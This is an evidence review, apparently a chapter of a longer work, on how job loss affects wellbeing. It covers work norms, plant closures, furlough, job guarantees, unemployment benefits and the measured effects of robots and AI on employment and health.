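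The explanation could be job quality rather than shame. People in poor neighbourhoods may have worse jobs, and so lose less when those jobs end. Howley and Knight themselves cite Australian research in which people in the lowest-quality jobs had mental health as bad as that of unemployed people, or worse.

A larger problem for predicting the effects of automation is that the English data include only one figure for each neighbourhood, from 2015. They can show how job loss feels where many people are already out of work, but not how it feels where many people lose their jobs within two or three years. People in areas with long-standing unemployment have had time to adjust their expectations, and those who found it hardest to live there may have moved away.

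### How strong is the work norm?

*The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (Stutzer and Lalive, 2003) measures attitudes toward unemployed people more directly than counting them does. It uses a September 1997 vote in which the Swiss decided whether to cut unemployment benefits by 1 to 3 percent. The cut would have saved taxpayers very little, so the vote probably reflects attitudes a good deal. Cantons with more votes for the cut also tended to have more people who did not reject the statement that someone who does not live off their own income is "useless" (a correlation of 0.55).

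Unemployed people were 35 percentage points less likely than employed people to rate their life satisfaction at 9 or 10 out of 10. Where support for the cut was one standard deviation higher, they were a further 17 or 20 points less likely to do so (the paper gives both figures). They also found work about 11 days sooner, against a typical spell of 140 days. This difference in job-finding speed was smaller in larger towns and among people who did not speak the local language well, which suggests that other people's disapproval plays a part.

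The local unemployment rate made no clear difference to unemployed people's satisfaction once Stutzer and Lalive accounted for the vote. If this is right, mass job loss would reduce the shame only if it changed what people think of those without jobs.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The survey covered about 6,000 residents when Swiss unemployment was below 5 percent, so probably no more than a few hundred were unemployed. Strict attitudes are also more common where jobs are plentiful, and people who can't find work in such places may have other problems. Stutzer and Lalive acknowledge that they could not rule out that a weak job market weakens the norm, rather than the reverse.

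Chadi found a smaller effect when he separated unemployment from dependence on others. The two can be separated in Germany because low-paid workers can receive welfare, while people who have just lost a job can live on insurance they paid for. He estimated that living in a household that received tax-funded benefits lowered life satisfaction by almost 0.3 points in Bavaria, where few people lived in such households, but had no effect in Bremen, where many did. Receiving unemployment insurance had no clear separate effect, perhaps because people feel less ashamed of a payment they regard as earned.

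In a comparison of 45 countries by Stam and colleagues (2018), cited by Howley and Knight, a stronger work norm was linked to lower wellbeing among retirees and disabled men without jobs, relative to employed people, but not among the unemployed. This is a reason not to treat the norm as a settled explanation, but countries differ in so many ways that it does not overturn the Swiss result.

Blame may also matter. Clark and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which unemployed people were less satisfied with themselves when they had no outside cause to blame. Someone replaced by a machine along with everyone else in their occupation would have such a cause. But at the time of the Swiss vote, after several years of unusually high unemployment, a former senior labour ministry official still claimed that at least two-thirds of the unemployed were addicts or "work shy".

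### What happens when a region loses its main employers?

The studies so far mostly compare places with more and less unemployment, but economists have also studied sudden shocks that hit some places much harder than others. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson examined competition from Chinese imports in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2014. An area that made furniture was far more exposed than one that made aircraft. To exclude causes specific to the United States, they predicted each area's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

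On average, import competition reduced young men's employment and earnings more than young women's. Where men's employment and earnings fell relative to women's, fewer people married, fewer children were born, and a larger share of mothers were unmarried. More children in these places lived in poor single-parent households. More young men were neither working nor studying, and more died early. The early deaths are almost certainly a harm, but none of these outcomes measures wellbeing, and some people may prefer to stay single.

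*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2020) studies a change in American trade policy in 2000 that removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods. The possible increases varied by industry, so some counties were more exposed to the change than others. Deaths from drug overdoses rose more in the more exposed counties, specifically among white people. This difference did not exist before the policy changed, and it remained when Pierce and Schott adjusted for state laws on opioids.

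The clearest figures come from a 2020 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues, which compared 29 American counties near a car assembly plant that closed with 83 similar counties near plants that stayed open. Five years after a closure, the annual rate of opioid overdose deaths among working-age adults was 8.6 per 100,000 higher than expected without the closure (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6), an increase of about 85 percent. The rise was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at about 20 per 100,000.

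Young men are less likely than older men to have had long careers at the plant. Many of those who died may never have worked there, but lost the chance at a job they had expected to get. If so, studies that cover only laid-off workers miss part of the harm.

These deaths also depended on the supply of drugs. The same closures in a country without an opioid epidemic would presumably have caused fewer overdoses, though perhaps more deaths from drink. The comparisons measure how exposed places fared relative to less exposed ones, so they can't show what would happen if every region were hit at once. In that case people could not move to a region with a stronger economy, and the national government would have fewer prosperous areas to tax.

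### East Germany and Russia after communism

East Germany came closer than any American county to losing its work all at once. Its constitution made work both a right and a duty, as Chadi notes, and nearly every adult had a job. After the currency union with West Germany in July 1990, many factories could not compete, and employment fell by roughly a third within about three years.

Average life satisfaction in the German panel fell by about half a point between 1990 and 1991, then gradually recovered. Births fell by more than half within a few years. In *Money Does Matter!* (2004), Paul Frijters, John Haisken-DeNew and Michael Shields attributed 35 to 40 percent of the recovery in life satisfaction to rising household incomes.

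The recovery is encouraging because it happened while unemployment was still high. But East Germans also gained political freedom, West German pensions and the chance to move west, and a much richer state paid for early retirement and temporary jobs. No one can tell how they would have fared if they had lost jobs without these gains. The recovery was also an average, and most East Germans were working or retired, so the unemployed may not have recovered.

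In Russia, men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Many Russians lived in towns built around a single factory or mine, which often also ran the housing, clinic and nursery. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues studied such towns in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns in post-Soviet Russia* (2017). During most of the 1990s, the death rate among working-age men was about 13 percent higher in towns whose main employers had been privatised quickly than in towns whose main employers had been privatised slowly.

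This is weaker evidence about job loss than it may seem. Many Russian men formally kept their jobs but lost their security and went unpaid for months. Alcohol also became much cheaper, inflation wiped out savings, and health care deteriorated. Comparing towns controls for these nationwide changes but not for differences in how local services coped. Russia shows how deadly the collapse of a whole economic system can be, whereas automation would presumably increase output.

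### What furlough showed

In spring 2020, governments paid millions of people not to work. The British furlough scheme paid 80 percent of employees' wages, up to £2,500 a month, and covered almost 9 million people at its peak. Unlike most people who are laid off, they had a secure income and a reason for being at home that everyone understood.

In *The Impact of Reduced Working Hours and Furlough Policies on Workers' Mental Health* (2022), Senhu Wang, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues compared furloughed people with others in a national survey. People who had lost their jobs in the first months of the pandemic had clearly worse mental health, while furloughed people fared much more like those who had kept working. At least for a few months, not working seems to do little damage to people who keep their job and most of their pay.

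Some people still missed their jobs badly. Collier's essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, draws on interviews and press reports that the anthropologist Claudia Strauss collected about Americans who returned to work after the lockdowns. Most had enjoyed the time off but were very relieved to go back. One woman at a visitor centre asked what was left to do once "you've done all the projects at your house". These are individual stories, and reporters may have been less likely to write about people who were happy at home.

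Furloughed workers also expected to return to their jobs. A furloughed waiter still had an occupation, colleagues who sent messages, and an uncertain date when the restaurant would reopen. The German figures on job prospects suggest how much this expectation could matter. The pandemic also disrupted the lives of the people furloughed workers were compared with, many of whom were working from a bedroom or in fear of infection. Furlough is therefore good evidence that idleness alone is not immediately harmful, but it provides almost no evidence about people who lose their jobs permanently.

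### People who were never expected to earn

The most hopeful comparison is with groups for whom living without a wage was normal. Collier begins with 18th-century aristocrats, who had money and servants and saw no dignity in paid work. Judging by their memoirs, they spent much of their time competing for rank. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles, argued for years about heraldic emblems and who could wear which hat in front of dukes.

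Collier's more recent example comes from Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in an American Midwestern city. Nearly all lived on their husbands' money, and they filled their time with hosting and with raising funds for operas and hospitals. About a third disliked the volunteering but felt obliged to do it. One spoke of "that illusion of being useful". On the whole they enjoyed their lives, which Collier describes as not bad but small. She argues that people can find meaning without work, but they need some way to earn the respect of their peers. When they can't earn it through work, they tend to seek it through family and class, and to exclude outsiders.

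That argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Memoirs come from people who cared enough about court life to write about it, and the women Ostrander studied were a small and very privileged group. Neither source includes a measure of wellbeing or a comparison with similar people who worked. These people had also been raised for the lives they led, whereas an accountant laid off at 45 has spent decades learning to value something else.

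Citizens of the rich Gulf states seem closer to a future in which machines do the work, because migrants do most of it for them. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) reports that migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. The essay is from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and it contains no data on how Qataris feel. Many Qatari citizens also still work, often for the government. Collier looked for good ethnographic studies of Gulf men and found none. The Gulf shows that a state with enough oil and gas can support its citizens this generously, but so far it provides little evidence about their wellbeing.

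Barnett and colleagues give a better example of a changed norm, which is child labour. Children as young as five once worked on farms, but rising wealth over the 19th and 20th centuries allowed families to stop depending on their work. People came to see childhood as a time for school and play, and most countries banned much of child labour. This suggests a work norm can disappear for a whole age group. But the change took generations, and school gave children somewhere to go each day and a recognised task.

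### When machines took over housework

Of the large groups in these comparisons, only housewives had their work taken over by machines. Stevenson describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the hard labour from running an American home in the 20th century. At first this didn't free much time, because people came to expect whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework.

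In Stevenson's account, the work began to feel pointless before women had anything to replace it. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Over the following decades, many women found new roles in education, public life and especially paid work. The share of women who were in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century.

This history shows that people can feel a loss of purpose even when they keep their income and their place in the family. It does not show how large the loss was, or that appliances caused it. Women also gained legal rights, better access to education and reliable contraception, and many had wanted careers long before they had these appliances. The new roles did not clearly make them happier, either. Stevenson cites her earlier research with Justin Wolfers, which found that American women's wellbeing declined in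 the 1970s and 1980s, while their roles were changing fastest.

The comparison is also less reassuring for people who lose paid work. Housewives could move into a growing job market where employers increasingly wanted them, but if machines displaced workers in both offices and factories, those workers would have to find purpose outside paid work.

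## What protects people who stop working?

The best-tested protection for people without work is another job, created by the state if necessary. Randomly assigning people to jobs or job-search courses has generally made them feel better. The evidence on unemployment benefits comes from differences in benefit rules and is more mixed. People who work short hours or belong to clubs also fare better, but this evidence is mostly correlational. Choosing when to stop working probably helps too, as the early-retirement studies suggested.

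### A guaranteed job

In Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that now includes Marienthal, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The scheme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. Some then found jobs with ordinary employers, usually with a wage subsidy, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and renovation. They earned the minimum wage for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, and could work part-time if their health or family required it. Nobody turned down a job, although there was no penalty for refusing.

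With only 62 people in the first intake, a simple random draw could easily have put most of the healthier ones in one group. Kasy and Lehner sorted them into 31 pairs with similar characteristics, such as age, sex, education, health and past unemployment. They picked one person from each pair at random to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early starters had jobs and the late starters had just begun training.

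This comparison has two limits. The late starters knew a job was coming, which may already have cheered them up, and by April they were due to start work too. Kasy and Lehner therefore also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without the scheme. The table shows both comparisons. Every outcome except income is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Early versus late starters, 2021 | Participants versus other towns, 2022 |
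|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +€392 | +€136 (could be zero) |
| Benefits of work | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Social inclusion | +0.24 (could be zero) | +0.07 (could be zero) |
| Social status | −0.01 (could be zero) | +0.13 |
| Reported change in wellbeing | +0.13 (could be zero) | +0.18 |
| Depression symptoms | +0.05 (could be zero) | +0.04 (could be zero) |

The "benefits of work" index covers Jahoda's five latent functions and financial strain. In 2021, participants improved most clearly on financial strain and social recognition. Time structure improved by only 0.05, which could be chance. That is surprisingly little for the function most associated with Marienthal, but it matches the Rohingya experiment, in which a calendar of working days made no difference.

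The early starters also scored 0.73 on a separate wellbeing scale, compared with 0.58 for the late starters. Kasy and Lehner report this gain as statistically significant, but they tested only for improvement. It falls just short of significance on the more usual test, which allows for change in either direction. They found no effect on depression, but that result is also inconclusive because only 42 people answered those questions.

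Expecting a job seems to have helped people before the job began. While still waiting to start, late starters rated their social status 0.12 higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. This fits the German finding that unemployed men who expected to find work easily were much more satisfied than those who did not.

Participants received a job and more money together, so the trial can't separate their effects the way the Rohingya experiment did. But in the 2022 survey, their income advantage had shrunk by about two-thirds while their advantage on the benefits-of-work index had not shrunk, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2022 comparison is weaker than the randomised one, though, because about three-quarters of participants answered the survey but only 30 percent of people in the other towns did.

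A job guarantee could also take work away from other people. To check for this, Kasy and Lehner compared the Gramatneusiedl area with a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had followed the same path since 2011. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to that average, and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. Total unemployment fell by about 1 point, but this could be ordinary fluctuation, because roughly three in ten towns without the scheme had a fall at least as large relative to their own comparison averages.

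The guarantee did not lead many people into ordinary jobs. Over three and a half years, participants spent 555 more days in work than unemployed people in the other towns, but 518 of those days were in subsidised jobs. Public spending on each participant was €1,092 a month, 28 percent more than the €850 spent per person elsewhere on benefits and conventional programmes.

### Help with looking for work

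Job-search courses have been tested in larger trials than job guarantees have. The best known is JOBS, which Amiram Vinokur, Richard Price and their colleagues developed at the University of Michigan. In five half-day sessions, groups of unemployed people practise finding vacancies and presenting themselves to employers. They also rehearse coping with rejection, so that the first few refusals don't make them give up.

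In the second trial, JOBS II, researchers randomly assigned 1,801 recently unemployed people either to be invited to the course or to be sent a booklet on job hunting. Two years later, the invited group was more likely to have jobs, earned more, had fewer symptoms of depression and was less likely to have had a major depressive episode in the past year. Only a little over half of those invited attended, so the effect on attendees was probably larger than the average across everyone invited. People at high risk of depression when the trial began benefited most in the early follow-ups.

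Some of the improvement in mood must have come from the jobs people found. There is some evidence that the course also helps people who do not find one. In the first JOBS trial, which had 928 participants, those still unemployed afterwards were more motivated to keep looking if they had been in the course group. A Finnish version with 1,261 participants reduced distress six months later. But motivation to search is useful only while there are jobs to find, and neither result shows that a course would sustain people through years without work.

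Swedish evidence on other schemes suggests that being in a workplace helps wellbeing more than being kept busy. Mattias Strandh (2001) compared unemployed Swedes in different programmes and found that only workplace placements had a strong positive effect on mental wellbeing. Vocational training and general "activation" had much weaker effects. Caseworkers and the unemployed themselves decided who joined which programme, so healthier people may have been more likely to enter workplaces. Still, Jahoda's theory would predict this pattern, since even a temporary job supplies colleagues and a shared task.

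Job-search trials can also exaggerate how much a course would achieve if everyone took it. Suppose 100 people compete for 40 vacancies, and a course makes 50 of them better at interviews. They might get 25 of the jobs, leaving 15 for the other 50. A trial would show employment 20 percentage points higher among those who took the course, although 40 people would have found work with or without it. Kasy and Lehner cite a large randomised trial in France, by Crépon and colleagues (2013), in which job counselling harmed the prospects of other job seekers. The problem would be worse if automation left few vacancies.

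### More generous unemployment benefits

Nobody has randomly given unemployed people higher or lower ordinary benefits on a large scale, so economists compare people whom the rules treat differently. (Trials of basic income are a separate case, discussed in the section on people who no longer need a wage.)

The most serious outcome in these studies is suicide. In *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026) tracked American counties each quarter from 1995 to 2010. Suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose sharply in the quarter after a mass layoff, but they rose less where state unemployment benefits were more generous. Raising the maximum weekly benefit by about $100 offset more than 25% of the average increase.

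The exact quarter of a layoff is close to random, but a state's benefit level is not, and states that pay more may also have better mental-health care, which could itself reduce the harm. Hill and colleagues found no rise in overdose deaths after layoffs and no protective effect of benefits against them. This is consistent with the rise in overdoses near closed car plants, because the researchers who studied those plants measured deaths over five years, and addiction may take longer than a few months to kill.

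Unemployment insurance also seems to reduce the physical harm of job loss in Brazil. Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2024) found in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* that losing a job in a mass layoff raised men's risk of death by 23 percent, and that access to unemployment insurance offset part of the damage. Lost income explained only some of the harm. About half of the harm came from external causes such as accidents and violence, so the figures may not apply to safer countries.

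In Austria, workers aged 40 and over could claim unemployment benefits for 39 weeks instead of 30. *Effects of unemployment insurance duration on mental and physical health* (Ahammer and Packham, 2023) found that the extra nine weeks reduced the share of women with an antidepressant prescription by 0.9 percentage points, or 11 percent. Opioid prescriptions also fell. There was little sign of any effect on men, even though unemployment usually harms men more. Extra rest is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the extension lengthened time out of work by only about four days on average for men and women combined. Knowing that the money would last may have mattered more.

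In July 2012, when unemployment was near its peak, Spain cut the unemployment benefits that new claimants would receive after their first 180 days from 60 to 50 percent of previous earnings. *Unintended Health Consequences of Decreasing Unemployment Insurance Generosity During an Economic Recession* (Flores, Benavides and Serra-Saurina, 2024) compares affected people with others whose benefits would have run out before the cut applied. The cut raised the probability of a doctor-certified sickness absence by 1 to 2 percentage points, doubling or tripling it. Financial stress could explain the increase, but people also had a reason to claim sick pay, which remained at up to 75 percent of earnings. Flores and colleagues think both played a part.

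The most precise study, *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Healthcare Use* (Päällysaho, 2026), found no effect of higher unemployment benefits on health care costs. It examined about 340,000 spells of unemployment in Sweden, where benefits rise with past wages up to a cap. As with the American disability pensions, an effect would appear as a bend in the results at the cap, but there was no bend in health care costs. An extra krona of benefit changed these costs by at most 0.08 kronor in either direction during the first 40 weeks. The study found no clear effect for men, women or their partners.

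However, health care costs are an imperfect measure of health. Extra money can reduce stress, so people need less treatment, but it can also help them afford treatment they would otherwise put off. The two effects could cancel out. The Swedish data also leave out visits to family doctors, where many people with mild depression would go first.

Even so, the Swedish result makes it unlikely that somewhat higher benefits would prevent much serious illness in a country with cheap health care and a strong safety net. Benefits seem to matter more for people who would otherwise be poor, or whose benefits are about to run out. Likewise, extra money from American disability pensions reduced deaths among the poorest recipients but not clearly among those with the largest pensions.

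Few of these studies measured life satisfaction. Hill and colleagues cite a comparison of 26 countries by Voßemer and colleagues (2018), which found that unemployment harmed people's wellbeing less where benefits were more generous, but found no such difference for their health. This is only a correlation, and countries with generous benefits differ from others in many ways.

### How few hours of work are enough?

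If work protects people for reasons other than pay, a small amount of it might be enough. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that the minimum needed to get the mental-health benefit of a job was between one and eight hours a week. They used a British panel study of 84,993 people of working age and compared each person's answers in years with and without work.

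Unemployed men who started working one to eight hours a week scored 1.11 points better on the General Health Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 36, and those who started working 36 to 40 hours scored 1.78 points better. For women, the gains were 0.93 and 1.16 points. A very short working week gave men about 60 percent of the benefit of a full-time job, and women about 80 percent. These figures are adjusted for household income, so they mostly reflect something other than the wage.

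The estimate for men is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.0 points. Kamerāde and colleagues report no significant difference between very short and full-time hours, but that may be because few men work such short hours. Among men who already had jobs, those working 8 to 16 hours scored 0.70 points worse than full-timers. Those working one to eight hours scored 0.67 points worse, though the true difference could be zero.

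The results for life satisfaction were less consistent. Men's rose by 0.52 points on a scale from 1 to 7 when they moved from unemployment to a very short working week. Women's rose clearly only at 20 to 24 hours, by 0.13 points. The University of Salford's press release, *One day working week is all we need to get mental health benefits of work*, put the men's gain at around 30 percent, but the paper's figures imply about 11 percent, from 4.72 to 5.24.

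Selection is the main problem, because some people may have taken a Saturday job only after their mental health improved. Kamerāde and colleagues checked whether people's wellbeing in one year predicted their hours in the next, and mostly it did not. But because the interviews were a year apart, this check would miss someone who recovered in spring and started work in summer. People also usually have a reason for taking such short jobs. Many probably have a working partner or children to look after, so short hours may suit them better than they would suit a laid-off engineer.

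In a Danish study, however, people who worked very few hours had a higher risk of depression than full-time workers, according to *Study Links Low Work Hours With Depression* on OHS Reps, an Australian website for workplace safety representatives. This could also be a selection effect, because people in poor health may be unable to work more.

The best evidence that a small amount of work helps comes from the Rohingya trial, whose participants became less depressed while working only about seven and a half hours a week. The trial did not compare short hours with long ones, so it doesn't show that a little work helps as much as a full-time job. The quality of the work probably matters too. *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing*, What Works Wellbeing's summary of 99 studies, concludes that how far people recover after finding work depends on how good the new job is.

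### Company and useful roles

Most research on how company and a sense of usefulness protect people who stop working concerns retirees, because they have to find both without an employer. The main randomised trial took place in Baltimore, where researchers assigned 702 applicants either to Experience Corps, a programme that placed people aged 60 and over in primary schools, or to a comparison group. Those in the programme helped children with reading and other tasks for about 15 hours a week over two school years.

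Tara Gruenewald and colleagues (2016) found that the volunteers had a stronger wish to contribute to the next generation than the comparison group, and a stronger sense that they were doing so. The difference was present after four months and after two years. This sense of contributing is close to purpose, though narrower, and the finding does not show that the volunteers were more satisfied with their lives. In a smaller group of 111 participants who had brain scans, regions important for memory grew slightly in male volunteers but shrank in men in the comparison group. Most participants were women, so the finding about men needs a larger trial.

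All the participants had applied to work with children. People might benefit much less if the state required them to volunteer, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a 40-year-old who still wanted a career.

Belonging to clubs and other groups may protect people who retire, but the evidence is correlational. Niklas Steffens, Alexander Haslam and colleagues (2016) followed 424 people in England for six years after they retired. Among those who had belonged to two groups before retirement, such as a sports club and a church, the estimated risk of dying over those six years was 2 percent if they kept both, 5 percent if they left one and 12 percent if they left both. People who left groups also reported a lower quality of life.

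Illness could also explain this, since heart failure may make a woman leave her choir and later kill her. Steffens and colleagues adjusted for health at the start of the study, but this doesn't account for illness that began later. They didn't find the same pattern among similar people who were still working, which is some evidence that groups matter more after retirement. But only 28 of the retirees died, so a few more or fewer deaths could change the result considerably.

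In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, or sense of purpose in life, from 0 to 10. Stevenson reports that people with little of it were much more likely to take no part in volunteering or community activities, and that taking part mattered much more for purpose than income did. Here too, the cause could run in either direction, because people who already have a sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

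The final table lists the protections by strength of evidence, with trials first.

| Protection | Best study | Evidence | Effect | Needs an employer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed job | Kasy and Lehner | Small randomised trial, plus comparison towns | Higher income and more of the benefits of work; no clear change in depression | Yes, but the state can be the employer |
| Job-search course | JOBS II | Randomised trial | More people in work and fewer symptoms of depression after two years | Yes, for the job itself |
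| Volunteering in schools | Experience Corps | Randomised trial of older people | Stronger sense of contributing to the next generation | No, but someone has to organise it |
| Higher benefits | Hill and colleagues | Natural experiment | $100 more a week offset over a quarter of the rise in suicides after layoffs | No |
| One to eight hours of work a week | Kamerāde and colleagues | Panel study | Distress about 1 point lower out of 36 among unemployed people who started work | Yes |
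| Keeping group memberships | Steffens and colleagues | Correlation | Six-year risk of death 2 percent with two groups kept, 12 percent with both lost | No |

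## What have robots and AI done to wellbeing so far?

Industrial robots have made factory work safer, but parts of the United States that added more robots also had more deaths and worse mental health. German workers, few of whom lost their jobs to robots, seem to have fared better. AI has not yet put enough people out of work for researchers to run a similar test, and its measured effects on people who still have jobs are small and mixed.

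### How much work has AI taken?

American payroll records showed no sign of widespread job loss from AI by mid-2026, but young people in exposed occupations had fallen well behind. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

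Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with what it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations was lower by

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. It opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

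Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them. Both facts suggest that AI explains at least part of the gap.

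Results from other countries are mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the UK. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked workers' use of chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

Older Americans may also be losing work. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) followed workers aged 55 and over for a year at a time. Since ChatGPT's release, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure has added 0.5 percentage points to their chance of stopping work within the year. The model predicts a rise from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for computer programmers, but only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent for painters.

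More of the exposed older workers became unemployed, while the share who said they had retired hardly changed. This suggests that most of those who left were pushed out, which seems to do the most harm. Sanzenbacher warns that cuts to government research could explain part of the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, but their totals could easily miss an extra half-point of exits a year if employers replaced the people who left with others of similar experience.

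All this is far short of mass displacement. Many of the young people affected were never hired, so they had no job to lose. The closest earlier evidence is the Swedish study of school-leavers, in which early unemployment was associated with worse mental health up to age 42. Payroll records do not show how the young Americans feel or whether they found other work.

### More robots, more deaths

Factories have used robots long enough for economists to study the effects on whole local areas. As in the studies of Chinese imports, economists estimate each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect people's health, such as a shortage of fit workers, so researchers use European firms' robot purchases to predict American ones.

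*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Before 1990, the areas later most exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other areas.

*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) found that automation between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among Americans aged 45 to 54. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, though the pattern differed by age and sex. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to eight more deaths per 100,000 men in this age group and four more per 100,000 women.

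The people who lost their jobs probably account for only some of these deaths. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in employment means 200 fewer workers per 100,000 adults. If eight of those 200 died each year because they lost their jobs, the group's annual risk of death would rise by 4 percentage points. The normal risk for American men of that age was about half a percentage point. Even if middle-aged men lost jobs at twice the average rate, their risk would rise by 2 points, which is four times the normal risk. Sullivan and von Wachter found a much smaller increase of 50 to 100 percent in the year after a layoff. Either the estimate is too high or robots also harmed people who kept their jobs or never worked in a factory, as happened when trade hit whole regions.

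Public policy seems to have reduced the harm. Automation led to fewer additional suicides and overdose deaths among middle-aged men in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Other differences between states may explain this result, but it fits the evidence that higher unemployment benefits reduce suicides after mass layoffs.

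### How work can get safer while prospects get worse

In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) measured how raising robot exposure by one standard deviation, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, affected injuries and mental health in American local labour markets from 2005 to 2011.

| Outcome | Effect of one SD more robot exposure |
|---|---|
| Work injuries | 1.2 fewer per 100 workers a year (−16 percent) |
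| Injuries serious enough to require days off work | No clear change |
| Deaths from drugs or alcohol | +10.5 percent |
| Days of poor mental health in the past month | +14.9 percent |
| Suicides | No clear change |

American adults typically report three or four days of poor mental health a month, so the increase is about half a day. The actual changes over these years were smaller, because exposure rose by only 0.28 SD. A rise of that size would have added about 3 percent to deaths from drugs or alcohol and 4 percent to days of poor mental health. The period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, which hit car-making areas especially hard and may explain some of the apparent effect of robots. Using European data would not fully remove this problem if the crisis had similar effects on the industries installing robots in Europe.

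The fall in injuries is easier to believe, because Gihleb and colleagues found it in manufacturing and not in sectors with few robots. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, summarises a study of 18 European countries which also found that 10 percent more robots per worker reduced injuries by about 2 percent, but deaths at work by only 0.07 percent.

The findings of safer work and worse mental health can both be true because injury rates cover only people who still work in the factory, while the figures on deaths and mental health cover everyone in the area. Suppose a factory has 100 workers. Each year, 3 of the 20 workers in the paint shop and 4 of the other 80 are injured, so the factory's rate is 7 per 100. If robots take over the paint shop, the rate falls to 5 per 100, whether the 20 painters move to safer jobs in the factory or lose their jobs.

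In Germany, more workers seem to have moved to other work than in the United States. Gihleb and colleagues followed individual German workers and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced reported disability by 5 percent, with no clear effect on mental health or life satisfaction. They point to research showing that German manufacturers retrained many workers, and that employment shifted to services mainly because young people started their careers in services. The contrast with the United States suggests that losing a job, or fearing its loss, does more harm than the robots themselves.

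That conclusion is tentative, because Abeliansky and Beulmann (2021) used a different method on the same German survey and found that robots worsened workers' mental health. The effect was concentrated among men and people in routine jobs, and job insecurity seemed to explain it. In *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, robots were also associated with worse mental health among manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, but not among those in between.

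### Does work feel less meaningful next to a robot?

People who keep their jobs may find them less meaningful. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in 14 industries. Doubling the number of robots per worker lowered the meaning people saw in their work by 0.9 percent and their autonomy in how they did it by 1 percent.

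The number of robots per worker rose by an average of 389 percent between 2005 and 2020. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, by the same researchers, calculates that this reduced the average worker's sense of meaning by 3.4 percent, or about 0.17 SD on their scale, which has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. But the figure comes from multiplying the effect of the first doubling by 3.9. A 389 percent rise is a nearly fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings. If each doubling has the same effect, the reduction is only about 2 percent, or 0.1 SD.

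The loss of meaning was similar whatever people's education or tasks, but only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. Those who worked with computers, and so probably controlled or programmed the machines, kept their autonomy.

These results concern meaning at work, which is narrower than purpose in life. People who lost their jobs are not in the data, and some of those who stayed may have ended up with duller tasks.

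### What is known about workers exposed to AI

The best long-run data come from Germany. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, 2025) uses the German household panel from 2000 to 2020 to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. On average, it finds no significant effect of AI exposure on life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health. Physical health improved slightly, mainly among people without a degree, possibly because their work became less physically demanding.

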